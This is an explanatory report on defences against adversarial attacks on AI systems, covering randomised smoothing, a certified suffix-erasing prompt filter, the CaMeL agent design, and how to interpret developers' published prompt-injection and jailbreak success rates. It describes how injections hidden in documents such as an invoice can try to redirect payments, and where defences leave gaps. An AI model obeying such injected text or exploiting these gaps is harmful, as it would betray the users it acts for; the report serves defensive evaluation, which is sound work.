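Randomised smoothing is the best-known method for images. The defended classifier makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, labels them all with an ordinary classifier and returns the most common label. A small change to the original picture only slightly changes the mix of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how far the guarantee extends. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the winning label has probability at least p_A, and every other label has probability at most p_B, then the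 output stays the same for every change with a Euclidean length below

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.64. The classifier estimates p_A from a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate itself has a small, chosen chance of being wrong.

On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier labelled 49% of test pictures correctly with a certificate covering every change shorter than 0.5. This distance is small. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a standard picture has about 150,000 of them, so a change of length 0.5 spread evenly over the picture would alter each value by a third of one brightness level out of 256. Stickers on a road sign and rotated photographs are far outside the certificate. More noise extends the certified distance but makes the pictures harder to recognise, and certified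 accuracy fell to 37% at a distance of 1.0.

Certified defences also exist for text, with similarly narrow threat models. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposes a filter that checks a prompt, then checks it again with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on up to a limit such as 20. It blocks the prompt if any version looks harmful. If an attacker appends a suffix of up to 20 tokens to a forbidden request, one of the versions is the original request, so the filter blocks the prompt as long as it recognises that request as harmful.

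Each prompt now needs 21 checks, so if the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, 19% of harmless prompts would trigger at least one false alarm. The certificate also doesn't cover attacks that rewrite the request, as most successful attacks on language models in the last few years have done.

### Agents that keep data away from decisions

Another kind of guarantee comes from an agent's design. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system designed to limit what an injection can do even if it fools the model that reads it.

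Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the plumber's latest invoice. One language model sees only this request and writes a short program to find the invoice, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. A second model reads the invoice and returns the two values, but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Hidden text in the invoice can't add a step such as forwarding the user's e-mails, because the program was complete before the second model read the invoice.

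The hidden text could still make the second model return the attacker's account number. CaMeL addresses this with security policies that the software checks before each action. A policy might allow payments only to accounts in the user's address book and require confirmation for any other. The guarantee is therefore only as good as the policies, and users who have to confirm many actions may start approving them without reading them.

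On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of ordinary tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and used nearly three times as many tokens. Some tasks don't fit the design. If a user asks the assistant to do whatever the latest e-mail from the boss requires, nobody can write the program before reading the e-mail. The design also doesn't protect the content of an answer, so a hostile review can still distort a summary of hotel reviews.

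CaMeL would let the company with the 2% filter replace a statistical claim about known injections with a logical claim about a class of actions. The company would still have to test whether the software and policies worked as intended, but it could test a much smaller part of the system.

### Robustness figures from developers

Developers publish most of their robustness results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. The table lists figures for models released in 2026, and the last column converts each figure to a failure rate.

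| Model | Test | As reported | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's prompt injections, 15 attempts | 2.0% attack success | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% attack success | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive injections in coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% attack success | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct injections written by an automated attacker | About 0.05% failed | 0.05% |
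| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | Known injections in connectors | Score of 1.000 | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Direct injections | 99.99% robust | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injections | 97.13% robust | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Cyber-security jailbreaks | 91.5% refused | 8.5% |

The Opus 5 results come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and the Fable 5 result comes from Digital Applied (2026). For OpenAI's models, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the automated attacks, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports the connector test. Both GPT-6 Sol figures come from Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026). OpenAI gives the refusal rate for Astra in its account of the model's development.

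#### Attackers and attempts

OpenAI's connector test uses known injections, so a perfect score covers only known attacks. The tested model's predecessor, GPT-5.5 Instant, had already scored between 0.998 and 1.000, which leaves almost no room to detect an improvement. The same document describes a harder jailbreak test in which an attacker uses strategies from OpenAI's internal red-teaming and adapts to the model's answers over several turns. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has separate sections for static and multi-turn jailbreaks.

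Anthropic reports the number of attempts more often, but its rates can still be ambiguous. If 0.41% is the share of Fable 5's scenarios that the attacker broke at least once in 200 attempts, the model is very robust in that test. If it is the share of all attempts that succeeded, there were 0.82 successes per scenario on average, and the attacker could have broken anywhere from 0.41% to 82% of scenarios, depending on how evenly the successes were spread.

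Google has published less. According to VentureBeat, it said Gemini 3, released in late 2025, had "increased resistance to prompt injections" and reported improvements over earlier models, but not absolute success rates. Like the defence success rate, a relative improvement doesn't show how often attacks still succeed.

#### Sample sizes and judges

No attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios. This is a strong result, but the true success rate for similar scenarios and attacks could still be as high as 2.3%.

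In OpenAI's multi-turn test, the grader scores each response by whether it would meaningfully help someone do harm, which is stricter than checking for a refusal. The reported figure is a worst-case success rate for the defender. As the attacker's budget grows, both the model and the grader have to withstand more jailbreaks, and OpenAI expects the results to vary more, calling them "directional rather than definitive". This warning suggests that some of the failures measured at high budgets may be the grader's errors.

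#### Which system did the attacker face?

OpenAI ran the jailbreak test on the model without the full set of production safeguards, such as the classifiers that screen conversations. It also ran its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings available to users, because most usage happens there. The results therefore describe one layer of protection at the most commonly used settings. ChatGPT users face more layers, and OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk, so no single success rate applies to all users.

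Anthropic sells the same model in two configurations. Fable has extra safeguards in biology and cyber security, while Mythos relaxes them for vetted customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states in each section which configuration it tested. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) keeps the two configurations for the newer pair. Anthropic looked for flaws in Fable 5.1 and found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It compared Mythos 5.1 with its earlier models and reports that Mythos 5.1 is the most robust yet on an external prompt-injection benchmark. Neither result automatically applies to the other configuration.

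Even the system prompt changes the outcome. In tests of Opus 5, Anthropic found that the safety instructions on its chat site made the model handle harmful requests better than it did through the API without a system prompt. A company building on the API should not expect the chat site's results.

### Which comparisons between companies hold up

The figures support some comparisons between successive models from one developer, where both figures come from that developer's account of the same test. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. On OpenAI's cyber-security jailbreaks, refusals rose from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Comparing figures from separate documents is riskier, even when they come from the same company. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change, so readers should generally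 not compare its latest scores for disallowed content with those in older cards.

GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% on indirect injections isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%, because the two rates come from different sets of attacks and the Claude figure gives the attacker 15 attempts. GPT-6 Sol might be the more robust model if OpenAI's attacks were stronger, and the real gap might be much larger than 0.87 points if they were weaker. The improvements aren't directly comparable either. Failures fell by 64% from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 and by 79% from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but one figure concerns prompt injections and the other jailbreaks.

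The best basis for a ranking is a benchmark that an outside party runs on every company's models with the same attacks, number of attempts and judge. Readers still need to check who ran each model and in what configuration. According to Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, its figures for other developers' models generally come from those developers' own publications or from public leaderboards, though Anthropic sometimes ran the tests itself. Only figures from a shared test can rank the models, and the ranking applies only to the versions tested, which may not include the filters that customers would have.

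Rankings also go out of date quickly, and newer models aren't always more robust. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI observed regressions in jailbreak resistance while preparing GPT-6.2 and responded by adjusting what the models refuse. A buyer who chose GPT-6.2 because of GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% would be relying on a test of a different model.
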